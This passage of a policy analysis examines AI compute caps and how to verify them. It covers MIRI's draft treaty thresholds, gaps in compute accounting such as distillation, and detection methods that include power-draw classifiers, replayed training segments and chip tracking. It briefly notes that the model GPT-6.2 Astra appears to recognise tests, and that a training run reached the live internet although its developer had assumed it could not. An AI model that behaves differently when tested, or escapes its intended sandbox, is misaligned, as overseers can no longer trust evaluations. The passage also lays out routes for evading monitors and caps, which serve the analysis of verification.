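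In the ten versions where safety research doesn't also improve capability, catastrophe risk is at most 0.28 percentage points higher than if the regulator had known the technology and picked the best of the constant shares Gan tested. The difference is small because the regulator can work out in advance how much customers lose and how much delay there is under each division, and because roughly the same division is best in all ten versions.

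If safety research also speeds up capability, the loss rises to 5.9 points in the main case. Development then finishes sooner and customers lose less than planned, so an informed regulator would have demanded more safety research. This worry is realistic because a method for making models follow instructions can also make them more useful.

A rule can lose little from ignorance of the technology and still be unsafe. Under the main case's limit on lost services, the best constant shares of computing power leave a 57.7% chance of catastrophe even when the technology is known. A schedule that starts with over a third of computing power in safety research and reduces that share as capability rises lowers the chance to 51%, with the same loss of services to customers. A regulator can also write such a schedule in advance, so a binding rule can change as capability rises.

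Gan also examines whether the extra safety research should take computing power from customers or from capability research. If capability research uses half of all computing power, taking it from customers is cheaper, provided they can use the freed capacity once development ends. If capability research uses more than 64%, slowing that research is cheaper. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so it doesn't prove that capability research's share is above 64%.

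Checking such shares would be hard at present. Anthropic plans its compute as a single pool instead of by task. It estimated that safety used about 6% of its research compute in 2026, but Gan notes that the estimate relied on rough labels for a single week. An auditor would also have to decide which work counts as safety research, and a company required to meet a minimum share would have an incentive to apply that label generously.

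### Who could measure the hazard?

A risk ceiling is even harder to check, because an inspector can't measure the hazard directly. The catastrophe has never happened, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. A year without a catastrophe is also weak evidence that a company has stayed under the ceiling. If the ceiling were 1% a month, a company exactly at it would have an 89% chance of getting through the year without a catastrophe, and a company running a 5% risk each month would still have a 54% chance.

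Assessors would have to reason from tests, incidents and the developer's safeguards, and could reach very different answers. A 75% chance of catastrophe implies 13 times as much accumulated hazard as a 10% chance. If two assessors disagreed by that much, one could put a company at exactly 1% a month and the other below 0.1%, and a company that could choose its assessor would choose the second. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the subjectivity of risk assessment makes the system vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government, which could pick its assessors in the same way.

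The evidence can mislead even an honest assessor. An assessor who had accepted OpenAI's assumption that its model couldn't reach the live internet would have underestimated the risk of the September training run. Good test results are also less reassuring for a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which shows signs of recognising tests.

Assessors would also have to work quickly. In Gan's scenario, the hazard at full speed rises from the ceiling to 24 times the ceiling in about five months, roughly doubling every month. If an assessment takes a month, a company just under the ceiling at the start could be at twice the ceiling by the time the regulator reads the result. Assessors would therefore have to forecast the hazard of the next model instead of reporting on the current one, and they would need access to unreleased models to do it.

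Given these problems, a direct ceiling on risk seems too uncertain to enforce by itself. Risk assessments would be more useful for deciding where to set a limit on something inspectors can count, such as the size of a training run. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit can work this way, with the regulator using its judgement only when it resets the level. A bad assessment would still produce a bad limit, but the developer would know before starting a run whether it was legal, and a dispute about the hazard would not delay enforcement.

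## A treaty ceiling on training compute

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty that caps the size of training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China keep the cap in place until superintelligent AI can be built safely, which may take decades. The drafters accept that governments don't yet have the political will to sign it, but the draft is a good test case because it gives specific numbers for almost every part of a cap.

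### The purpose of each number

The main ceiling forbids any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much, and Llama 3.1 405B about 40 times. A run at the ceiling costs around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. The drafters don't think today's leading models threaten humanity, but they set the ceiling below those models because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs. They also expect a treaty to take one or two years to come into effect, and by then better algorithms will make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP more capable. The draft cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting limits below existing levels.

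A lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, mainly to control models that already exist. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers have published the weights of many of them. A treaty couldn't stop people from using those copies, but it could prevent large modifications. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of Meta's post-training for Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which would exceed the ceiling. But small modifications can also be effective. Researchers raised a much smaller model's score on a standard mathematics test from 45% to 68% using about 2% as much compute as its original training, and the ceiling wouldn't prevent that.

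As written, both ceilings apply to each run separately. Ten post-training runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP on the same model would each be legal but would together use nine times the post-training ceiling. Inspectors could refuse to approve such runs, but a limit on the total compute added to any one model would be clearer.

The inspectors can refuse a training run only if it exceeds 10²² FLOP. Before starting a run that large, a developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. Models of this size have so far seemed harmless, and a hobbyist is unlikely to train one by accident. The drafters want to monitor them partly to find out whether algorithms are still improving despite the treaty.

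States must also register every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100 chips and house it in a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own more. The registration threshold is meant to make a forbidden training run on unregistered chips too slow to be practical.

### How far 16 chips can get

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s when it works with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, 16 of them achieve

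16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

They therefore need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. MIRI's estimates are shorter because the drafters assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's speed.

| Limit | 16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation | 8-bit numbers, 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, 10²² FLOP | 18 days | 7 days |
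| Post-training ceiling, 10²³ FLOP | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| Training ceiling, 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years | 2 years |

A developer can't hide computation by using 8-bit numbers, because the draft counts each 8-bit operation as a full FLOP.

The cluster limit protects the training ceiling fairly well, since a secret run would take two to five years and someone may notice it. It protects the post-training ceiling much less, because someone with 16 unregistered chips and a downloaded model could exceed that ceiling in ten weeks.

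A data centre with 100,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. The draft lets large data centres keep running existing models, so inspectors would need to know at all times what the chips are doing.

### Who may change the ceiling

A technical body would manage the limits under an executive council, whose first two members would be the United States and China. The head of the technical body could change a limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and each council member would have a veto. Companies would have no vote, so they couldn't release themselves from the limit as Anthropic did. The draft treats every unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so no one would have to prove what a developer intended.

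The vetoes make the ceiling hard to raise, but also hard to lower for more than a month. If the two governments disagree, the ceiling stays where it is and becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. A better default would be a schedule that lowers the ceiling each year unless both governments agree to stop.

The technical body may also allow larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests. These exceptions only have to avoid a veto, not win a vote. A government or company that wanted to loosen the treaty would probably find it easier to ask for a generous exception than for a higher ceiling.

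### Higher ceilings and limits on speed

Other proposals allow far more computation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI internationally. Four of them give figures: the MIRI draft, a 2025 plan for a "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

| Proposal | Total computation banned above | Speed banned above | Licence or monitoring from |
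|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ FLOP (post-training: 10²³) | – | 10²² FLOP, or more than 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

If costs rise in proportion to compute, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost around a billion dollars, compared with a million for a run at MIRI's ceiling.

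The speed limits greatly affect how large a training run can get in practice. At Miotti and colleagues' limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, roughly the peak speed of 10,000 H100s, a run would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so a run of normal length would reach only about 10²⁶. At Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, a run can reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 116 days, so his limits on speed and total compute take effect at about the same point.

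The ceiling in *A Narrow Path* is a thousand times higher than the one in Miotti's 2023 proposal, although the speed limit offsets part of the increase. Leading models had grown in the meantime, and a ceiling far below them requires more of companies and governments.

The right level also depends on what the cap is for. MIRI mainly wants to prevent superintelligence, which might allow a ceiling somewhat above today's models if anyone knew how far above was safe. Someone worried about job losses would want a ceiling so low that no new model could outperform the existing ones. A higher ceiling is easier to police, because a run on 100,000 chips is more conspicuous than one on 1,000, but MIRI gave this little weight. It chose a low ceiling because it thinks one set too high could be fatal. The drawback is that developers couldn't train new models even as large as some that people already use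 without catastrophe. The ceiling is only ten times the level at which the European Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

### What counts towards the total

A developer can stay under a ceiling on total computation by not counting some of it. The EU has had to deal with this problem because the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to "cumulative" training compute. A cap would need the same definition of cumulative compute, and developers would have a stronger reason to exploit any gaps in it than they do under a threshold.

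Under the Act's preamble, the total covers activities meant to improve a model before deployment. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's guidelines include initial training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training data produced by a model). Researchers disagree on the details. Erben and colleagues would count computation that directly changes the final model or produces training material tailored to it. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count all the computation the developer uses for the project, with a few exemptions.

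| Computation | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training of the final model | Count | Count |
| Training a larger model that teaches the final one | Usually leave out | Count, unless another developer published it for free |
| Synthetic data that other models could reuse | Leave out | Count |
| Discarded runs | Leave out | Count |
| Work done only to reduce risk | No special exemption | Leave out |

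Distillation is the most serious gap. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", and the student gains much of the teacher's ability with far less compute. In an early example described by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, a student kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Casper and colleagues point to DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million, excluding the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model that helped train it.

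The Commission's guidelines count the original model's computation towards a distilled version, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). If the treaty did the same, it would forbid all distillation from models above 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft instead defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters. Read literally, this excludes the original model's training and the computation used to generate examples for the distilled one. Dozens of models are already above the ceiling, so distillation could become an effective legal way around it. Inspectors could keep distillation off the list of approved techniques, but that list applies only to runs above 10²² FLOP. Casper and colleagues' exemption for free models would also be a mistake here, because many of the strongest models available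 for distillation are free.

Generating data can take far more computation than training on it. AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 540 times as much computation to choose each move as to learn from it. Erben and colleagues would count this computation toward the cap, because the games were tailored to the model at that point in its training. They would exempt computation used to generate data that any model could use, partly because an auditor can hardly tell which model wrote a given text. That difficulty is real, but the exemption would encourage developers to shift as much computation as possible into generating such data.

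Erben and colleagues leave discarded runs out of a model's compute total because these runs add more to general knowledge than to a particular model. Casper and colleagues reply that developers often train several versions and keep the best. The MIRI draft counts some of this work, since its definition of a training run includes large-scale searches for the best training settings. An annual cap on each developer's total training compute would remove the need to assign every failed experiment to a model.

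A developer could also train several models just below the ceiling and combine them. If the combined model uses different parts for different questions, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest part. They accept that developers could hide computation this way but have seen no sign that it is becoming common, though a binding cap would give developers a reason to do it.

### Some computation matters more

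Even a complete count of training compute gives every FLOP the same weight, although some kinds of training improve a model more per FLOP than others. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1. OpenAI probably built o1 from GPT-4o by adding training in step-by-step reasoning. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a test of difficult science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI estimates that the added training used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's initial training compute, and that more of the initial kind of training would have made almost no difference. Part of the gain comes from letting o1 reason for longer when people use it.

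This is a problem for accounting rules that ignore small items. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the total compute, unless the regulator asks about them. The reasoning training that produced o1 could fit within that allowance. Similarly, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold is about 130 times MIRI's post-training ceiling.

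MIRI's separate ceiling for post-training is therefore one of the better features of the draft. DeepSeek spent roughly a fifth of R1's computation on post-training, about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is eight times what the draft would allow. But a fixed limit on post-training becomes less restrictive over time, just as a fixed limit on the whole run does.

### How better algorithms loosen the cap

MIRI cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to about a third each year. If this continues, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three years will be as effective as a run 27 times as large would be today. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the factor is 216. The next table also gives the ceiling that would keep capability constant.

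| Years after the cap begins | Extra effective compute at 3× a year | Ceiling needed | Extra effective compute at 6× a year | Ceiling needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3× | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 6× | 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 2 | 9× | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 36× | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP |
| 3 | 27× | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 216× | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP |

The real rate is uncertain. MIRI writes that more recent data suggest a much faster trend than threefold but gives no figure, so the sixfold column is only illustrative. An average also hides sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A treaty could lower its ceiling to match a steady decline in the computation needed, but another advance like the transformer might make the ceiling too high before anyone could change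 it.

The cap itself might slow progress in algorithms. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* notes that some improvements in algorithms depend on large training runs or are worthwhile only at large scale. Its author also doubts that developers barred from larger runs could shift much effort into better algorithms. If this is right, past rates of progress overstate how quickly better algorithms would weaken a cap, but no country has capped training for long enough to test this.

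Lowering the ceiling every year would work only for a while. After three years at the sixfold rate, the ceiling would have to be below the 10²² FLOP at which MIRI's monitoring starts. Sixteen unregistered H100s could reach it in about nine days. Eventually, ordinary consumer computers would be powerful enough to matter.

Under the draft, states would also forbid work on better algorithms for general-purpose AI and research that could undermine the monitoring, while still allowing specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The drafters think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, so governments could watch for breaches through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. They admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. A research ban would also be much harder to define and check than a ban on large training runs, because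 developing a useful idea may take only a few chips. But without some control over research, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP can't keep AI at its present level for more than a few years.

A threshold for extra duties can move up instead. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. If the higher threshold misses a dangerous model, the Commission can still designate that model as posing systemic risk. A cap has no such backup unless the treaty also gives someone the power to ban individual models below the ceiling.

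### Computation after training

A cap on training compute doesn't limit inference, so developers can still improve a model's results by letting it reason for longer or giving it tools. Epoch AI cites Claude Code, which gives Anthropic's models access to outside tools and databases and makes them much better at programming without further training.

The MIRI draft lets people keep using every model that existed before the treaty. Inference takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, so Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Even at 5% utilisation, 16 H100s could run it at about 1,000 tokens a second. A cluster too small to require registration could therefore run many copies of an agent built on a model trained with 40 times the ceiling's compute.

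The drafters chose not to control inference because doing so would require more intrusive measures. They argue that governments should stop training before anyone builds a model that is dangerous to run, and that once such a model exists, a treaty must control its use as well. GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability suggests that such a model may be close. A treaty adopted today on MIRI's terms would let OpenAI keep using Astra, both for customers and inside the company, so the cap would at best keep the danger from growing.

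Aguirre's limit on inference speed covers part of this gap. It would prevent a single system from running extremely fast, but wouldn't necessarily stop thousands of slower copies from running in parallel.

### Would lifting the cap cause a jump?

Critics argue that a temporary cap only postpones progress, which then arrives all at once. Chipmakers keep producing chips while the cap is in force, and developers can use them for much larger training runs when it ends. This unused capacity is called an overhang.

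Training compute could in principle jump sharply when a cap ends. According to Erben and colleagues, training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If developers built up capacity at that rate during a three-year cap, they could then train with 64 to 125 times as much compute. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, effective compute would grow by a factor of about 1,700 to 3,400.

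AI Impacts replies that this requires developers to escape the cap, either because it ends suddenly or because they find a way around it, and then to catch up quickly with where they would otherwise have been. They are unlikely to catch up fully, because developers learn from each larger run. A developer would do better at a run of 10²⁸ FLOP if it had managed one of 10²⁷ the year before. Under a cap, developers also earn less from new models and attract less investment, so they would probably buy fewer chips than my simple multiplication assumes. How much of the lost ground they could recover is unknown.

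A sudden end is easier to imagine, because a cap might expire on a fixed date, a court might strike it down, or a new government might repeal it after a rival country's breakthrough. Governments can reduce this risk by raising the ceiling in steps, or by replacing it with a rule that allows larger runs only after safety tests. The MIRI draft has no expiry date and ties the end of the restrictions to conditions such as years of proven success in making AI safe. It would also let the council limit chip production to replacements and modest growth, which would address the overhang directly.

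Whether a delay followed by a jump is worse than steady progress depends on how people use the delay. AI Impacts suggests that time is most valuable for safety when models are close to being dangerous, because researchers then have stronger models to study and a better idea of what to expect. A jump would cut that period short. In Gan's model an early pause greatly reduced the risk, but the lab used its computing power for safety research during the pause. A cap that leaves chips idle or serving customers would reduce the risk less.

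The ceiling would end most abruptly if a country withdrew from the treaty. As long as the large data centres remain, that country could exceed the ceiling within hours, leaving other states little time to respond. The drafters considered having states dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them, so that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but decided against it because people would lose the use of today's AI.

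## Checking a compute cap: declared and undeclared chips

A government can exceed a treaty's compute cap without withdrawing by training in secret, either on chips it has declared to the inspectors or on chips it has hidden from them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) build their scheme around this division in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. For declared chips, inspectors have to confirm that the owner describes the work truthfully, that the work is legal and that the chips do nothing else. They also have to confirm that nobody has a large stock of undeclared chips.

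A developer that wants to cheat needs to get past only the weakest of these checks. If inspectors would catch 95% of illegal runs on declared chips but only 30% of those on hidden chips, a careful cheat would use hidden chips and face a 30% chance of being caught, even if monitoring of the declared chips were perfect.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, taps on the data that chips exchange, and sensors that measure, for example, power draw. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle verify the whole agreement, so the others could still verify it if one failed. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain possible to circumvent until researchers have made much more progress, but the layers that rely on people could start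 with little preparation.

### From a chip count to a claim about training

Inspectors begin with a register of the chips at each site. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey for MIRI, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This could start immediately if governments let foreign inspectors in.

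The chip count sets an upper limit on how much a site can compute. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. To rule out a forbidden run of that size, inspectors have to account for more than 90% of those chip-hours. With 100,000 chips, they have to account for more than 99%. Inspectors can start from the owner's logs, but they need some way to check them.

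That would be difficult, because Baker and colleagues expect sensors outside the chips to have significant margins of error. A ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would be much easier to verify, because 100,000 H100s would have to run without interruption for almost ten months to reach it.

| Method | What it can prove | Trade secrets at risk | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register, inspections and cameras | How many chips a site has, and that they stay there | Few, mainly the site's size and location | Yes |
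| Workload classification | Whether chips are probably training a model or doing something else | Few, if sensors record only power draw | In the laboratory |
| Re-running part of a training run | That the declared run happened as described | The model, data and code, unless a secure facility protects them | The method does, but not a facility that rival states both trust |
| Limits on links between chips | That separate groups of chips can't easily train together | Almost none | Nearly, with small changes to existing equipment |
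| Taps on data between chips | That the traffic matches the declared work | Potentially many | Only in part, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |

### Telling training from other work

A chip draws power differently when it trains a model than when it serves one to customers. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 as it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. They could tell training, serving and other work apart with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings, even for models that were not in their classifier's training data.

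An inspector may have no examples of the forbidden work to learn from. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) therefore tests a monitor fitted only to the current a chip draws when it is idle or serving a model. The monitor treats everything else as suspicious. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When the chip alternated between forbidden training and permitted work, the monitor caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

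In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought classification by power draw would probably be difficult against a well-resourced state, so these results are encouraging. But the results come from laboratory tests in which the researchers invented the disguises themselves, and a state would have far more time and money to find better ones. Kimpson also found that incomplete or corrupt recordings of the permitted work can undermine the method.

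Using the measurements that chips already report would be cheaper. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) takes this approach, and its data include 59 disguised training workloads. The method needs no extra sensors and doesn't slow the chips down, but the inspector has to trust readings from hardware that the suspect controls.

Classification can't separate a legal training run from an illegal one. A site with permission for a run of 10²³ FLOP looks much the same when it trains a model ten times over the ceiling. Reinforcement learning is also hard to distinguish from serving customers, because the model spends much of its training generating answers, which is the same kind of computation. Classification is therefore most useful at sites that claim to do no training.

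### Repeating part of a training run

An inspector can check declared training by repeating small parts of the run and comparing the results. In *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying that a scientist did the training they report, the scientist divides the run into segments and saves the state of the model at the start and end of each. They record a hash of the saved data, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the data later. A random draw then decides which segments to check, using a number that didn't exist when the scientist recorded the hash. The verifier restores the model at the start of each chosen segment, repeats the training steps and measures how far the result is from the one on record.

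If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier checks k segments, the chance of checking at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. With 5% false segments, 60 checks give a 95% chance. If the run has 10,000 segments, the verifier repeats only 0.6% of the computation. With 1% false segments, the verifier needs about 300 checks for the same chance.

The calculation assumes that a false segment always fails the check. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer may be able to construct records of training that never happened, and that inspectors need further tests to catch them. *Training Witnesses* (2026) makes forgery harder by requiring each step to begin exactly where the previous one ended and to follow an algorithm the developer declared in advance.

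A developer hiding an illegal run could also submit accurate records of a smaller, legal one. Repeating part of the legal run wouldn't expose the illegal one, but it would show how many chip-hours the declared work needed. If the site used many more, its owner would have to explain the difference.

To repeat any of a developer's computations, the inspector needs the model, the data and the code, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest a computing facility where the inspecting side supplies and secures the chips and the inspected side controls everything that leaves the building. Ideally, only a verdict of "compliant" or "not compliant" would leave. Scher and Thiergart call a facility that both sides trust "a tall order".

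### Limiting and recording the traffic between chips

Chips that train a model together exchange large updates, while chips that serve a model to customers send little more than text. Scher and Thiergart therefore find limits on the links between chips especially promising. Inspectors could, for example, allow fast connections within groups of 128 chips and only very slow ones between groups. The inspectors would need access to the equipment but not to any code.

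Limiting the communication speed between groups of chips works much better with a high compute ceiling than with a low one. A group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP on its own in about seven and a half months, so inspectors enforcing MIRI's ceiling would still have to check what each group was doing. The same group would need more than 600 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Newer training methods need far less communication than older ones, so the permitted speed between groups would have to fall as those methods improve.

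Inspectors could also record the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes. This is much simpler than tapping every chip. The recording provides raw evidence for other checks, but doesn't address undeclared chips.

### False alarms and missed breaches

Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is not enough to establish a rate, but if every chip had the same rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have about 270,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could respond only when many chips raised alarms together, which would make a small illegal run easier to miss.

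The same problem arises when inspectors estimate the size of a run. In an invented example, the ceiling is 10²⁴ FLOP, and each year there are 200 legal runs of 0.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and two illegal runs of 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The inspectors' estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 15% of the run's true size.

| Inspectors raise an alarm above | Legal runs flagged | False alarms a year | Illegal runs missed |
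|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 23% | 46 | 6% |
| 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7% | 14 | 15% |
| 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.3% | 3 | 30% |

At the strictest setting, only about one alarm in 25 is real, so governments would soon stop taking alarms seriously. At the most lenient setting, about one in three is real, but almost a third of the illegal runs go undetected.

Better measurement reduces both errors. If the standard deviation were 7.5%, an alarm at 1.1 × 10²⁴ would flag about one legal run in 700 and miss 2% of the illegal ones. Developers can also reduce false alarms by leaving a margin below the cap. If legal runs stayed at 0.7 × 10²⁴, the strictest setting in the table would flag only 0.2% of them and miss 6% of the illegal runs.

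False alarms matter less if the first response is mild. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site more closely, and only later demand a temporary pause or impose partial penalties. As a last resort, Koopmanschap and Barten propose cutting the power to a declared site and continuing to check that it stays off. This option makes declared chips relatively easy to control even when inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing.

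### The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years over measurement errors of this kind. In 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to the equivalent of 150 kilotons of TNT. Each side estimated the size of the other's tests from seismic waves, with an uncertainty of about a factor of two, so a test estimated at 200 kilotons could have been legal.

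The estimates were also biased. Rock at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries seismic waves better than rock in Nevada, so American formulas based on Nevada tests made Soviet explosions look too large. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists thought the tests were within the limit. The United States refused to ratify the treaty without better verification.

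In 1988 each country let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site, using a cable buried near the bomb. A new protocol in 1990 allowed such measurements whenever a country planned a test above 50 kilotons, and the treaty came into force that December. Both countries had said since 1976 that they would respect the limit, but for 14 years neither could properly check whether the other did.

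A compute treaty could copy several parts of this solution. Before it took effect, the United States and China could run known workloads on each other's hardware and agree on how to convert power readings into FLOP. Closer inspection could start well below the cap, as it did at 50 kilotons for nuclear tests and as it would at 10²² FLOP under MIRI's draft. They could also agree on how to treat small errors. In 1974 the Americans and Soviets agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year wouldn't count as violations.

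A compute cap could hardly follow the timetable of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which entered into force sixteen years after it was signed. At the current pace of algorithmic progress, a fixed compute ceiling would be meaningless long before then. Nuclear tests were also easier to notice, because a large explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, while a training run may go unnoticed by anyone outside the building.

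### Finding undeclared chips

Tracking new chips is easier than finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the fast memory those chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at a handful of sites.

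Existing chips are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the facilities housing only 15% of the 20.2 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips without a known owner and leave about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for a hundred hidden clusters of 10,000 chips each.

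American export controls already give governments a reason to look for missing chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that officials inspect data centres by video, compare a buyer's declared use of the chips with its line of business, and audit how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer. The first two methods are relatively established, but the audits would be new. The paper presents export enforcement as a way to test methods that an AI treaty would need later.

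Large data centres can also be identified by the equipment they need to remove heat. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks too large for the building. In one test of satellite images, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all of the smaller ones. This is a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

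The next table compares what satellites can detect with how long a hidden cluster running at 40% utilisation would take to exceed two of the proposed ceilings.

| Hidden computing power | How it looks from outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | Distinctive cooling equipment | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | Cooling like that of a hospital or supermarket | 1 month | 80 years |
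| 100 H100-equivalents | Fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 800 years |

Satellites are therefore a reasonable safeguard for a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, but not for MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a cluster too small to recognise in satellite images could exceed within weeks. A government that hides a site might be able to exceed even the higher ceiling, since Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of 100,000 could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in less than ten months.

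Electricity records have similar limits. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for inspectors to look at each one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, but millions of ordinary businesses use about as much, so the smaller data centres would be hard to pick out. Inspectors would also need the local electricity company's cooperation, which a cheating government could block.

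### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

A secret cluster may be easier to detect through the people who build and run it than through its heat. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 contributors to its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it is 94%, compared with 18% for a team of 20. A government hiding a cluster would choose loyal people and watch them closely, so the real chances could be much lower. They will also fall if AI takes over more of the engineering.

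Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly meet employees in person, which makes it harder for a government to silence the employees. Interviews can also expose a lie if participants contradict each other. Both methods could reveal trade secrets, so the sides would have to agree on a narrow set of questions.

National intelligence agencies don't need the other government's cooperation, and they have decades of experience that a new international agency would lack. But other countries can't easily check what an agency claims to have found, especially if it won't reveal its source. A treaty that relied on American and Chinese intelligence would work best if each government investigated the other and smaller countries accepted the results.

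### Which proposals use which methods

The four proposals that set a ceiling rely on different checks. The table shows some of the methods that Koopmanschap and Barten found in each.

| Method | MIRI draft | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors at declared sites | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
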